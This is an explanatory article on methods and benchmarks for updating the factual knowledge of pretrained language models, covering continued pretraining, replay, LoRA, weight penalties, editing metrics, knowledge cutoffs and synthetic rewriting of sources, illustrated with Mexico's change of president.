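# Updating and Extending the Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models: Methods and Benchmarks

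## Knowledge stored in a model's weights and why it needs updating

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to generate text. During training it picks up many facts, such as capitals, birthplaces, chemical formulas, and who holds which office. These facts are stored in the network's weights (also called parameters), the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. The weights stay fixed after training, so some of the stored facts become outdated as the world changes. Researchers have developed several ways to give a model new or corrected facts after its initial training, including training it further, changing selected weights directly, and supplying text when a question is asked. They have also built tests to measure whether an update worked. Most controlled experiments with these methods and tests use models that have publicly downloadable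 weights and roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

Claudia Sheinbaum succeeded Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico on October 1, 2024. A model whose training text ends in 2023 will keep answering "Who is the president of Mexico?" with López Obrador until someone updates its knowledge.

### How training puts facts into the weights

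The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how models can keep learning, write the quantity that pretraining drives down as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

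where $T$ is the number of tokens in the sequence and $w_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. After each batch of text, the training algorithm works out for every weight which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. Text from 2019 to 2023 contains a great many sentences in which López Obrador's name follows a mention of Mexico's president, and raising the probability of the name in such places lowers the loss. Nobody enters the fact as a record. Nor does anything in the formula mark it as temporary, apart from whatever dates happen to stand in the surrounding words.

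Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each, attention and feed-forward. The model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Attention lets the vector at one position incorporate information from the vectors at earlier positions, so by the end of "The president of Mexico is", the vector at the last position contains information from both "president" and "Mexico". The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of all these matrices are weights. Many editing methods change the feed-forward matrices, on the hypothesis that they store associations between a subject and its attributes, while attention gathers the parts of the question. This division of labor is a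 useful simplification.

Pretraining yields a base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These are usually pairs of an instruction and a good response, and developers compute the loss only on the response. Fine-tuning can also teach the model facts, for instance through a few hundred questions and answers about Mexico's new government. If the further training instead uses ordinary text and the next-token loss above, researchers call it continued pretraining.

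Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common way around this. It leaves an original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The model then computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as $W$. After training, a developer can keep $B$ and $A$ separate and swap them in and out, or permanently add their product to $W$.

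Further training can damage what a model already knows, because facts share weights. The weights that help produce López Obrador's name also help produce thousands of unrelated outputs, and training on new text changes those weights without any check on the old outputs. The resulting loss of earlier knowledge or skill is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Luo and colleagues in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on. Among models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined more. The survey also covers work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that part of the measured decline was a recoverable loss of fit to the task, with the underlying knowledge still present, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented it.

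Chen and colleagues sort the traditional remedies into three families: mixing older examples into the new training data (replay), penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and placing the new learning in separate parameters. LoRA resembles the third family but offers only partial protection. It leaves the original weights unchanged, but the added product still changes what the model computes for every prompt, including those unrelated to Mexico.

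### Weights, prompts and the knowledge cutoff

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state or use from its weights alone, without being given the information in the prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's question and anything a developer or search tool adds. When asked who the president of Mexico is, an outdated model will usually answer correctly if the prompt includes the sentence "Claudia Sheinbaum became president of Mexico in October 2024." Without that sentence, it gives the old answer again because its weights haven't changed.

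Commercial developers routinely do this through the system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before each conversation, which can include news. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page, reproduces the English system prompt of one of the company's models. In the version dated November 9, Anthropic tells the model that the company suspended access to two other models on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. Anthropic adds that these events fall after the end of the model's training data, so the model knows of them "only from this notice". A test of parametric knowledge would have to leave out such a notice.

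The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or no text. In practice, this date is not exact. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's overview of a model released in September 2026, distinguishes the training data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge of the world is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but the training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A likely reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains less about the last months before collection ends.

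Retraining a model from scratch on fresh text would update its knowledge, but Chen and colleagues judge this too expensive to do frequently. Developers release new models with later cutoffs, sometimes only a short time before release (about two months for Fable 5.1), but a model stays in service long after that. Anthropic has said that it will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when the model's parametric knowledge will be more than a year old. Some facts, such as the contents of a company's internal files, also never reach public training text.

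### Adding, replacing and correcting

"Updating" covers three tasks that differ in difficulty. The first is adding a fact the model has never seen, such as the name of a minister who was unknown before Sheinbaum's appointments. The weights then contain no conflicting answer, but they may also contain very little to connect the new name to. The second is replacing a fact that has changed. The model should stop answering "López Obrador" to "Who is the president?" but still give that answer to "Who was president in 2020?". Hou and colleagues similarly describe the aim of keeping a model current as renewing outdated facts while retaining those that do not depend on time. The third is correcting something the model learned wrongly. If a model gives Guadalajara as the birthplace of Sheinbaum, who was born in Mexico City, the wrong answer should be removed for every date, along with anything the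 model would infer from it.

Replacing an old fact can be hard even when the new one was in the training data. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that the system prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026. By Willison's account, the older model would have denied that Trump was president without the line, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed victory in the 2020 election. The cutoff cannot be the whole explanation, since Anthropic gives August 2025 as the end of Opus 4.6's training data, more than half a year after the inauguration. The model was very probably trained on text about the new president, but years of older text seem to have outweighed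 it.

### Four criteria for a successful update

Researchers commonly use four measures to judge whether an update has worked. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it gives the new answer to rephrasings of that prompt. Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Portability is how often it draws correct conclusions from the new fact.

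*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) gives formulas for all four, which the table below puts in slightly simpler notation. Let $f^0$ be the original model and $f^t$ the model after $t$ updates. For a prompt $x$, let $a_t(x)=\arg\max_y f^t(y\mid x)$ be the updated model's most probable answer and $a_0(x)$ the original model's. $E_t$ is the set of updates, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and the desired answer $y$. $N(E_t)$ contains paraphrased prompts, $O(E_t)$ contains unrelated prompts, and $D(E_t)$ contains prompts whose answers are consequences of an update. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and "mean" is the average over the prompts in a set.

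| Criterion | Formula | Example prompt | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $\operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)\in E_t}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t(x)=y]$ | Who is the president of Mexico? | Claudia Sheinbaum |
| Generalization | $\operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)\in N(E_t)}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t(x)=y]$ | Which politician currently holds Mexico's presidency? | Claudia Sheinbaum |
| Locality | $\operatorname{mean}_{x\in O(E_t)}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t(x)=a_0(x)]$ | Who is the president of France? | Whatever the model answered before |
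| Portability | $\operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)\in D(E_t)}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t(x)=y]$ | In which city was Mexico's president born? | Mexico City |

If a tester tries ten rephrasings and the model answers "Sheinbaum" to eight, generalization is 0.8. The names of these metrics vary slightly between papers. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), which illustrates reliability with this same question about Mexico, calls generalization "generality".

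$E_t$ contains every update so far, so reliability after a thousand edits also measures whether the model has kept the first one. Locality compares the edited model with the original model rather than with the truth, so a model that was wrong about France gets full marks if its answer stays the same. Ren and colleagues write this condition with $f^t$ and $f^0$ themselves, which taken literally would require identical probabilities, though testers usually compare only the answers. Portability covers aliases ("the United Mexican States") and reversed questions ("Which country does Claudia Sheinbaum lead?") as well as chains of two facts. A model can fail on a chain even when the edit worked, because it may never have learned where Sheinbaum was born.

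No score means much on its own. An unedited model has perfect locality. A model that answers "Claudia Sheinbaum" to every question containing the word "Mexico" does very well on reliability and generalization, but would answer incorrectly if asked who was Mexico's president in 2020. A model that has memorized a single sentence can have full reliability and no portability.

### Where a new fact can go

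A developer can put the news about Mexico in broadly three places. The first is the existing weights, which can be changed by further training or by a calculated edit to a few matrices. The model then needs nothing extra when it answers, but the change may also affect related facts. The second is a set of added parameters, such as a small module trained to hold new facts. This leaves the original weights intact but requires a way to decide when the module should take effect. LoRA fits both categories, since its matrices start as additions and can later be merged into the weights. The third is text outside the network, which a retrieval system finds and places in the prompt. This text is easy to correct or delete, but the answer stored in the weights stays outdated, and the model reverts to it whenever retrieval fails to find the text.

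These approaches date from different periods. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in small networks in the late 1980s. The transformer dates from 2017, and retrieval augmentation, LoRA and the best-known methods for editing weights followed between 2020 and 2022. Web search in language models reached a mass audience later still, with the feature OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT search* on October 31, 2024.

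### How deployed assistants bridge the gap

Current commercial assistants combine weights that have a knowledge cutoff with a live search tool. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists cutoffs of May 18 and June 1, 2026, for its two latest models, so by early December their parametric knowledge was about half a year old. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, reads the first results and may then send more queries. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Google's Grounding with Google Search similarly connects its Gemini models to live web content.

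When search is off, the developer has to decide what the model should say about its knowledge being out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean-language page with the English prompt, covers almost exactly the Mexican case. For current officeholders, Anthropic instructs the model to give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. If a user claims that something happened after June 2026, the model should neither confirm nor deny it unless it can check. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published versions apply to some chats with web search turned off, and the company does not publish the versions it uses with search on.

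Software developers who build on these models have to connect them to current information themselves. OpenAI advises them to turn on its web search tool, or a file search tool for their own documents, to supply information from after a model's training cutoff. Without such a tool, or a prompt that contains the news, an application built on a model with a 2023 cutoff will still name López Obrador as Mexico's president.

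## Continued pretraining on newer text

The most direct way to update a model whose training text ends in 2023 is to continue training it on text written since then. This method does not require a list of which facts have changed, but it can damage the model's older knowledge, and much of the research is about limiting that damage.

*Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to measure what a model retains, updates and learns when it is trained on newer text. Jang, Ye and colleagues collected recent news articles as training text and wrote fill-in-the-blank test sentences about facts that do not change with time, facts whose answer had changed, and facts that were new. Eleven hired experts searched an older web corpus to decide whether a fact counted as changed or new. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of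 Large Language Models*, describe a ratio for such tests that divides the amount of knowledge a model forgot by the amount it updated or acquired, so a ratio below 1 means the model gained more than it lost.

### The procedure and its settings

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open-weight base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the five models with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, they used web pages from the crawls of March 2024 to June 2025. A crawl date records only when software fetched a page, so such a collection can also contain old pages that still name López Obrador as Mexico's president.

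The next step is to filter the pages, which came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection in which every page has a score for how much it would help a reader learn a topic. Keeping pages with a score of at least 4 left 6 billion tokens, and lowering the threshold to 3.5 left 40 billion. A strict filter saves computation and excludes junk, but it may also remove the only pages that mention some minor event.

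The learning rate scales every change to the weights. Developers lower it toward the end of pretraining, and a model that continues training at the low final rate learns little. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, therefore raised the rate again ("rewarming") and then let it decay a second time. In their experiments this increased both learning and forgetting, and they tested replay to reduce the forgetting. In models with 405 million parameters, varying the warm-up from none to 2 percent of the run made no apparent difference. Performance can also dip early in a run before it recovers, so an early check may make the run look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues call this pattern theoretically underexplained.

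With replay, the quantity that training drives down becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{new}}}[\ell_\theta(x)] + r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}[\ell_\theta(x)]$$

Here $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the next-token loss on a text $x$ for a model with weights $\theta$, $D_{\text{new}}$ and $D_{\text{old}}$ are the new and old collections, and $r$ is the replay fraction, the share of training tokens that comes from old text. With 6 billion new tokens and $r = 0.1$, a developer adds about 0.67 billion old ones. A higher $r$ protects more of what the model knew, but it requires more computation or leaves less room for new text, and it retrains the model on outdated answers along with valid ones. Across the studies that Chen and colleagues review, 5 to 15 percent of older text was usually enough to preserve general abilities. Outsiders often cannot replay the original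 text because most developers of open-weight models do not publish it. Öncel and colleagues deliberately replayed no old text.

A developer can train all the weights or only a LoRA. On questions about recent news, a rank-256 LoRA gave Llama-3.2-3B about nine-tenths of the improvement from full training, and a rank-128 LoRA gave nearly three-quarters. LoRA used less memory but was not measurably faster, since every step still runs through the whole frozen model.

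The last step is to repeat post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Training the finished assistant on raw text instead can destroy its ability to follow instructions, as Jindal and colleagues found in work reviewed by Chen and colleagues. Öncel and colleagues gave versions of two models with and without the update the same post-training, first on instruction examples and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The updated OLMo2-7B kept its advantage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the outcome depended on the learning rate of the update. At the lowest rate, the updated model answered 47.5 percent of after-cutoff questions correctly, compared with 48.5 percent for the model without the update. At ten times that rate, the updated model answered 51 percent correctly.

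### Results on six open models

The main test consisted of true/false and multiple-choice questions that software generated from daily news from January 2020 to June 2025. Öncel and colleagues scored the answers with Macro-F1. For each possible answer, this measure combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when that answer is correct, then averages the results. On a balanced true/false set, a model that always answers "true" gets 0.5 accuracy but only 0.33 Macro-F1.

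On average, the update raised Macro-F1 by 0.043 on questions about events after the cutoff and by 0.027 on questions about events before it. The last two columns of the table give percentages of all true/false questions about events before the cutoff.

| Model | Original training tokens per parameter | Macro-F1 change, after cutoff | Macro-F1 change, before cutoff | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
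|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 7.7% | 10.2% |

These effects are small. Retraining two of the models shifted their scores by up to 0.015, and each model's reported score uses the best learning rate tried, which probably inflates the averages a little. Models with more original training per parameter tended to gain less, but with six models and one clear exception, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation is not statistically significant.

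It is hard to tell how much of the gain is new factual knowledge. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their last crawl, so no training text could have covered the events. Five of the six models improved on these too, by 0.028 on average across all six. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorized articles. That seems right, but the result also suggests that a good part of the 0.043 gain comes from something other than recall of new facts, perhaps better guesses from more recent background or more familiarity with the question format. Gemma-3-1B's Macro-F1 on after-cutoff true/false questions rose from 0.49 to 0.60, while its accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. This pattern would appear if the model had at first favored one of the two answers and then stopped doing so.

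The amount of text mattered less than its quality. Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B scored no higher with the 40-billion-token collection than with the stricter 6-billion-token one, and OLMo2-1B scored about 0.02 higher. Scores leveled off within the first third of training in the two models checked.

Every model's average score over 13 standard tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its original value, but scores on some individual tests changed more. Both OLMo2 models lost 0.06 or more on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Öncel and colleagues describe this as the only test on which any model lost more than 0.02, but their results also show OLMo2-7B falling from 0.92 to 0.88 in basic arithmetic. OLMo2-1B gained 0.10 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

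They also conclude, from Gemma-3-1B alone, that factual knowledge and general skill need learning rates about a factor of ten apart. The model's scores on news questions peaked at a rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. At $3\times10^{-4}$, the rate with the best general average, they were slightly below the original model's. The entire rise in the general average came from three tests, chiefly a set of science questions on which the original model scored 0.43 and the other five models 0.92 or more. Arithmetic and sentence completion got worse. The higher rate may have taught the model to handle those three test formats more than it improved any general skill. The recommended $3\times10^{-5}$ also does not carry over to other models. OLMo2-1B, trained at close to that rate, scored slightly lower on the news questions than before the update, and did much better at $10^{-6}$.

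### Right answers that turned wrong

The study's main conclusion is that continued pretraining on web text causes no catastrophic forgetting. Average scores support this, but they hide losses when gains are larger. Gemma-3-1B answered 59 percent of the older true/false questions correctly before the update. Its answers to 13.1 percent of the questions then changed from right to wrong, so it lost more than a fifth of its correct answers. On older multiple-choice questions, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B lost more correct answers than they gained.

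Across 191 comparisons covering different models, learning rates, text collections and LoRA settings, runs that gained more answers also lost more. On the best-fitting line, each additional answer gained comes with about 0.6 more lost, plus a small constant loss. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses. Öncel and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the absence of forgetting as a net result.

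Some of the flips probably aren't caused by forgetting. A model that gets 59 percent of true/false questions right is guessing on many of them, and any retraining will change some guesses from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Comparing two separately retrained copies of the same model, question by question, would show how many flips are due to chance. The size of the gains is also uncertain. The net change in correct answers should equal the change in accuracy, but for OLMo2-7B on older true/false questions, the per-question results show a gain of 16.7 percentage points, while the accuracy results show a gain of 7.

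"No catastrophic forgetting" therefore means that the model's total knowledge does not collapse, but the model may still lose particular facts in the update.

### Re-crawled pages as hidden replay

Scores on older events rose because training on new crawls repeats a good deal of old material. Web crawlers return to pages they have fetched before, and only about 30 to 40 percent of the addresses in this study's crawls were new. A page on Mexican history first fetched in 2019 can turn up again in 2025, with the same text or a revised one. FineWeb removes near-duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because removing them everywhere left worse text. As a result, $r$ in the formula above is well above zero, although nobody set it.

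This explanation is plausible, and Öncel and colleagues argue that updating a model in practice involves this overlap. They report no run on the never-before-crawled pages alone, which would test the explanation. The result also may not carry over to a company that trains a model only on its own new documents, which have no such overlap.

They tested repeated updates by training Llama-3.2-3B on crawls from three successive half-years. Its score on events from before 2024 went from 0.536 to 0.535, and its score on the newest events matched that of a single large update.

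### Monthly updates over eleven years

A much longer series of updates did produce forgetting. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on the first release, then updated them on each later one in turn, using up to 440 billion tokens overall. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, roughly one for every two years of data, using 1.16 trillion tokens in total.

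The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter models with the largest budget. Each number is the extra next-token loss compared with a single model trained on all the releases together, so lower is better.

| Method | Extra loss on older months | Extra loss on the current month |
|---|---|---|
| Same learning-rate cycle every month, no replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Lower peak rate in each successive cycle | 0.058 | −0.002 |
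| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Penalty on changing the model's outputs (LwF) | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half of the tokens from older months | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half from older months, with falling peak rates | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Seven models trained from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Replay combined with falling peak learning rates nearly matched the retrained models on older text and beat them on current text, with 2.6 times less computation. Giving all months an equal share of the training tokens preserves performance on old text well, but by the hundredth month only 1 percent of the tokens are new. Without replay, the best peak learning rate for the monthly cycles was 30 times lower than the rate for the initial training. Earlier work, including that of Ibrahim and colleagues, had suggested returning to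 a rate similar to the initial one. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller, more frequent updates.

Li and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each month, so their models had hidden replay too, yet they still forgot without deliberate replay. Two likely reasons are the length of the series and the use of loss as the measure, since loss on a 2014 web page depends on its layout and wording as well as its facts. On a test that scores the names in Wikipedia articles, models without deliberate replay stayed competitive, and their results for a given month often peaked years after they had trained on that month's crawl. Later text seems to repeat general facts even where it doesn't repeat the style of old pages.

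More replay of older text helps on some subjects and hurts on others. It lowered the loss on documentation for NumPy, a Python library from the 1990s, but raised it for PyTorch, released in 2016, because much of the older text predates PyTorch. Using one replay fraction for an entire web crawl is therefore a compromise between subjects that change at different speeds.

These models are small by current standards. Chen and colleagues report that Xi and colleagues continued training a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, on a mixture with added Chinese text, and that it improved in both Chinese and its original language. That work extended the model to another language, so it does not show how well a model of that size replaces outdated facts.

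### Why replay works better than penalties

EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered before:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{new}}}[\ell_\theta(x)]+\frac{k}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the new text. In the second, $\theta_{0,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ before the update, $F_i$ estimates its importance for the old text, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no old text during the update, which makes it attractive, but in the monthly updates above it did far less than replay. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, offer a mathematical explanation. They analyze a simplified transformer with one layer, in which the score of a possible answer $o$ is

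$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_s z_s\,y_{o,s}$$

The sum runs over the tokens $s$ of the prompt. The attention weight $z_s$ sets how much token $s$ contributes, and $y_{o,s}$ measures how strongly $s$ is associated with the answer $o$. Training moves each $y_{o,s}$ toward a value that depends on how often $s$ and $o$ occur together in the current training text. The starting weights affect how long this takes but not the final value. If the current text is all new, the old associations eventually disappear.

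A penalty would normally change where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Wang and colleagues argue that here it mostly slows training, because the protection for everything associated with a token is only as strong as the smallest importance weight involved, and they expect some of those weights always to be small in a model that stores many facts. Replay, by contrast, changes the training target. Suppose a token goes with "López Obrador" in all the old text and with "Sheinbaum" in all the new text. With $r = 0.1$, the training target is 10 percent "López Obrador" and 90 percent "Sheinbaum". This is a drawback when a fact has changed, because replay preserves some of the wrong answer.

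Wang and colleagues tested the theory on multi-layer models. They trained Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on 20,000 more. Before the second stage, both models correctly completed about 95 percent of the original people's attributes, judged by the first token of the answer. After training on the new biographies alone, Pythia got 9 percent right and Qwen 25 percent. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did not help at any of three strengths, and it made Qwen worse. When old biographies, one for each original person, made up 10 percent of the second-stage text, Qwen kept 94 percent.

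A second condition is more informative, because no developer can replay every fact in a web-scale corpus. The replay text included two biographies for each person in half of the original group and left out the other half. Qwen still scored 83 percent overall. Even if it answered every question about the first half correctly, it must have scored at least about 66 percent on the omitted half, far more than the 25 percent without replay. So replay also protects facts that are missing from the replayed text.

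When the old training text is unavailable, a model can generate a substitute. Wang and colleagues prompted the original model with short, high-attention pieces of the new text and included its output in the training mixture. When this output made up 10 percent of the mixture, Qwen retained 65 percent of the original facts.

Penalties can help, so the theory is too strong if it means they never do. In Li and colleagues' experiments, EWC cut the extra loss on older months by a third, though the model learned the current month less well. The theory's proof covers one layer and facts in a fixed subject-relation-object form. The accompanying experiment used different invented people in its two stages, so the model never had to replace an old answer.

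### Training order and the speed of later updates

The order of text during pretraining also affects how quickly later training can change a fact in the model. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, invented at least 25,000 people whose employers and other details change between 2000 and 2024. They trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on each person's records, either in chronological order or shuffled. They then changed or added single facts by training a LoRA until the new value became more probable than its strongest competitor. The chronologically trained models needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps. When the text had no dates, replacing a fact in the largest models took 49 steps after chronological training and 118 after shuffled training.

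Zhao and Zhu derive a formula that predicts the number of steps:

$$\hat N = \frac{D_0}{\eta\,A\,\lVert g_0\rVert_1}$$

$D_0$ is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the competing value and the new one, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $A$ is a constant fitted once for all the models. The gradient $g_0$ measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss at the start of the update, and $\lVert g_0\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Predicted and observed step counts correlate at 0.91. $D_0$ was often about the same for both kinds of model. The advantage came mainly from the gradient, which was 1.2 to 2.8 times as large after chronological training, so each step had a larger effect.

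Models trained on text in chronological order answer well about the latest years but poorly about earlier ones. To address this, Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and kept only the recent ones in chronological order. A 110-million-parameter model trained this way retained its knowledge of earlier years and needed 16 to 44 percent fewer steps per update than one trained on fully shuffled records.

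The same chronological ordering also worked as a short stage of continued pretraining on Gemma-2-9B, an already pretrained model with 9 billion parameters. Later updates took 1.3 times fewer steps than on the original model, and 1.8 times fewer than after training on the same records in shuffled order. Ordinary web text would be harder to sort this way, because a page's crawl date does not show when it was written.

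## Teaching facts from a small source by rewriting it

Web crawls suit continued pretraining partly because they repeat the same facts many times. Thousands of pages report that Claudia Sheinbaum became president of Mexico, each in its own words and next to different facts. A company manual or a single news report lacks this variety, and a model learns surprisingly little from training on it directly. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, and it then answered questions about those texts worse than before. The usual remedy is to have a language model rewrite the source many times and to train on the rewrites.

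### Recitation without use

Suppose a model's only text about an invented official is "Rosa Ibarra, born in Puebla, became deputy energy minister in 2025." Repeated training on this sentence raises the probability of "Puebla" after the words "Rosa Ibarra, born in". The loss falls whether the model associates Puebla with the person or only with that string of words, so the training does not favor the association with the person, which is more useful.

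Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half. Models that had seen one biography per person could recite the biographies but answered few questions. Models that had seen several biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, answered nearly all of them. Inside the models trained on varied biographies, the vector at a person's name already contained facts such as the birthplace. In those trained on single biographies, a fact mostly became available only after the model had read the words that came before it in the original text.

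A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when asked about B, a finding that Berglund and colleagues (2023) named the "reversal curse". They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented people, with the name first for some people, the description first for others, and both orders for the rest. When given the description of a person whose name had always come first, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 percent of the time. The next-token loss explains much of this, because training on "The president of Mexico is Claudia Sheinbaum" adjusts the probability of her name after "Mexico" but not the probability of "Mexico" after her name. Models can answer in both directions when the sentence is in the prompt. Training text that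 states a fact in both orders largely avoids the problem, which is one reason to rewrite a source.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on question-and-answer pairs and varied the share of facts that the model did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. Once it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about other facts, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts learned. Stopping the training early prevented most of the added errors. A plausible explanation is that such training teaches a model to assert things that its weights don't support.

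Later results suggest that the damage depends on how the training text presents the facts. Yang and colleagues asked models to summarize articles from memory and used GPT-4 to sort the claims into true and false. When they requested longer summaries, the model trained on the raw texts added mostly false claims. A model trained on rewritten texts added true and important claims, and its false claims increased only slightly.

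More recent work also attributes part of the problem to recall. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Calderon and colleagues that even the strongest models fail to retrieve facts more often than they fail to store them. It also cites two studies in which reasoning before answering improved factual recall.

### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues' rewriting method, EntiGraph, aims to produce text that differs in content as well as wording. It works in three steps.

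1. A language model reads one source text and lists the important entities in it: people, places, organizations and concepts. For a report on Mexico's new government, these might include Sheinbaum, the energy ministry and the state oil company Pemex.
2. For a chosen pair or triplet of entities, the model receives the full source text again and writes about how those entities relate to each other in it. Yang and colleagues did this for every pair and for some of the triplets.
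3. The developer collects all of this text and runs ordinary continued pretraining on it, with some general text mixed in as replay.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. A text with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets. A generator asked only to paraphrase tends to return similar versions, whereas EntiGraph makes it write about something different by giving it a new pair each time.

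The 265 texts came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with multiple-choice questions about science fiction, journalism and other long texts. GPT-4 Turbo turned their 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this collection twice, drawing a tenth of the training text from a general web collection. They then asked the model 4,609 questions, each naming the article and author so that it made sense without the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 25.

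| Model | From memory | With source text supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.2 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.3 | 86.1 |

For the two Llama models, a retrieval system supplied passages and found the right article for 99.6 percent of questions. GPT-4 Turbo received the whole article. EntiGraph training raised the score by 16.7 points and retrieval raised it by 20.9, so training achieved 80 percent of the gain from retrieval. That percentage depends on how well the small base model can use the passages. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86 percent, which shows that the articles support far more correct answers than Llama 3 8B could extract from them. Training closed only about a third of the gap between the base model's score without retrieval and GPT-4 Turbo's score.

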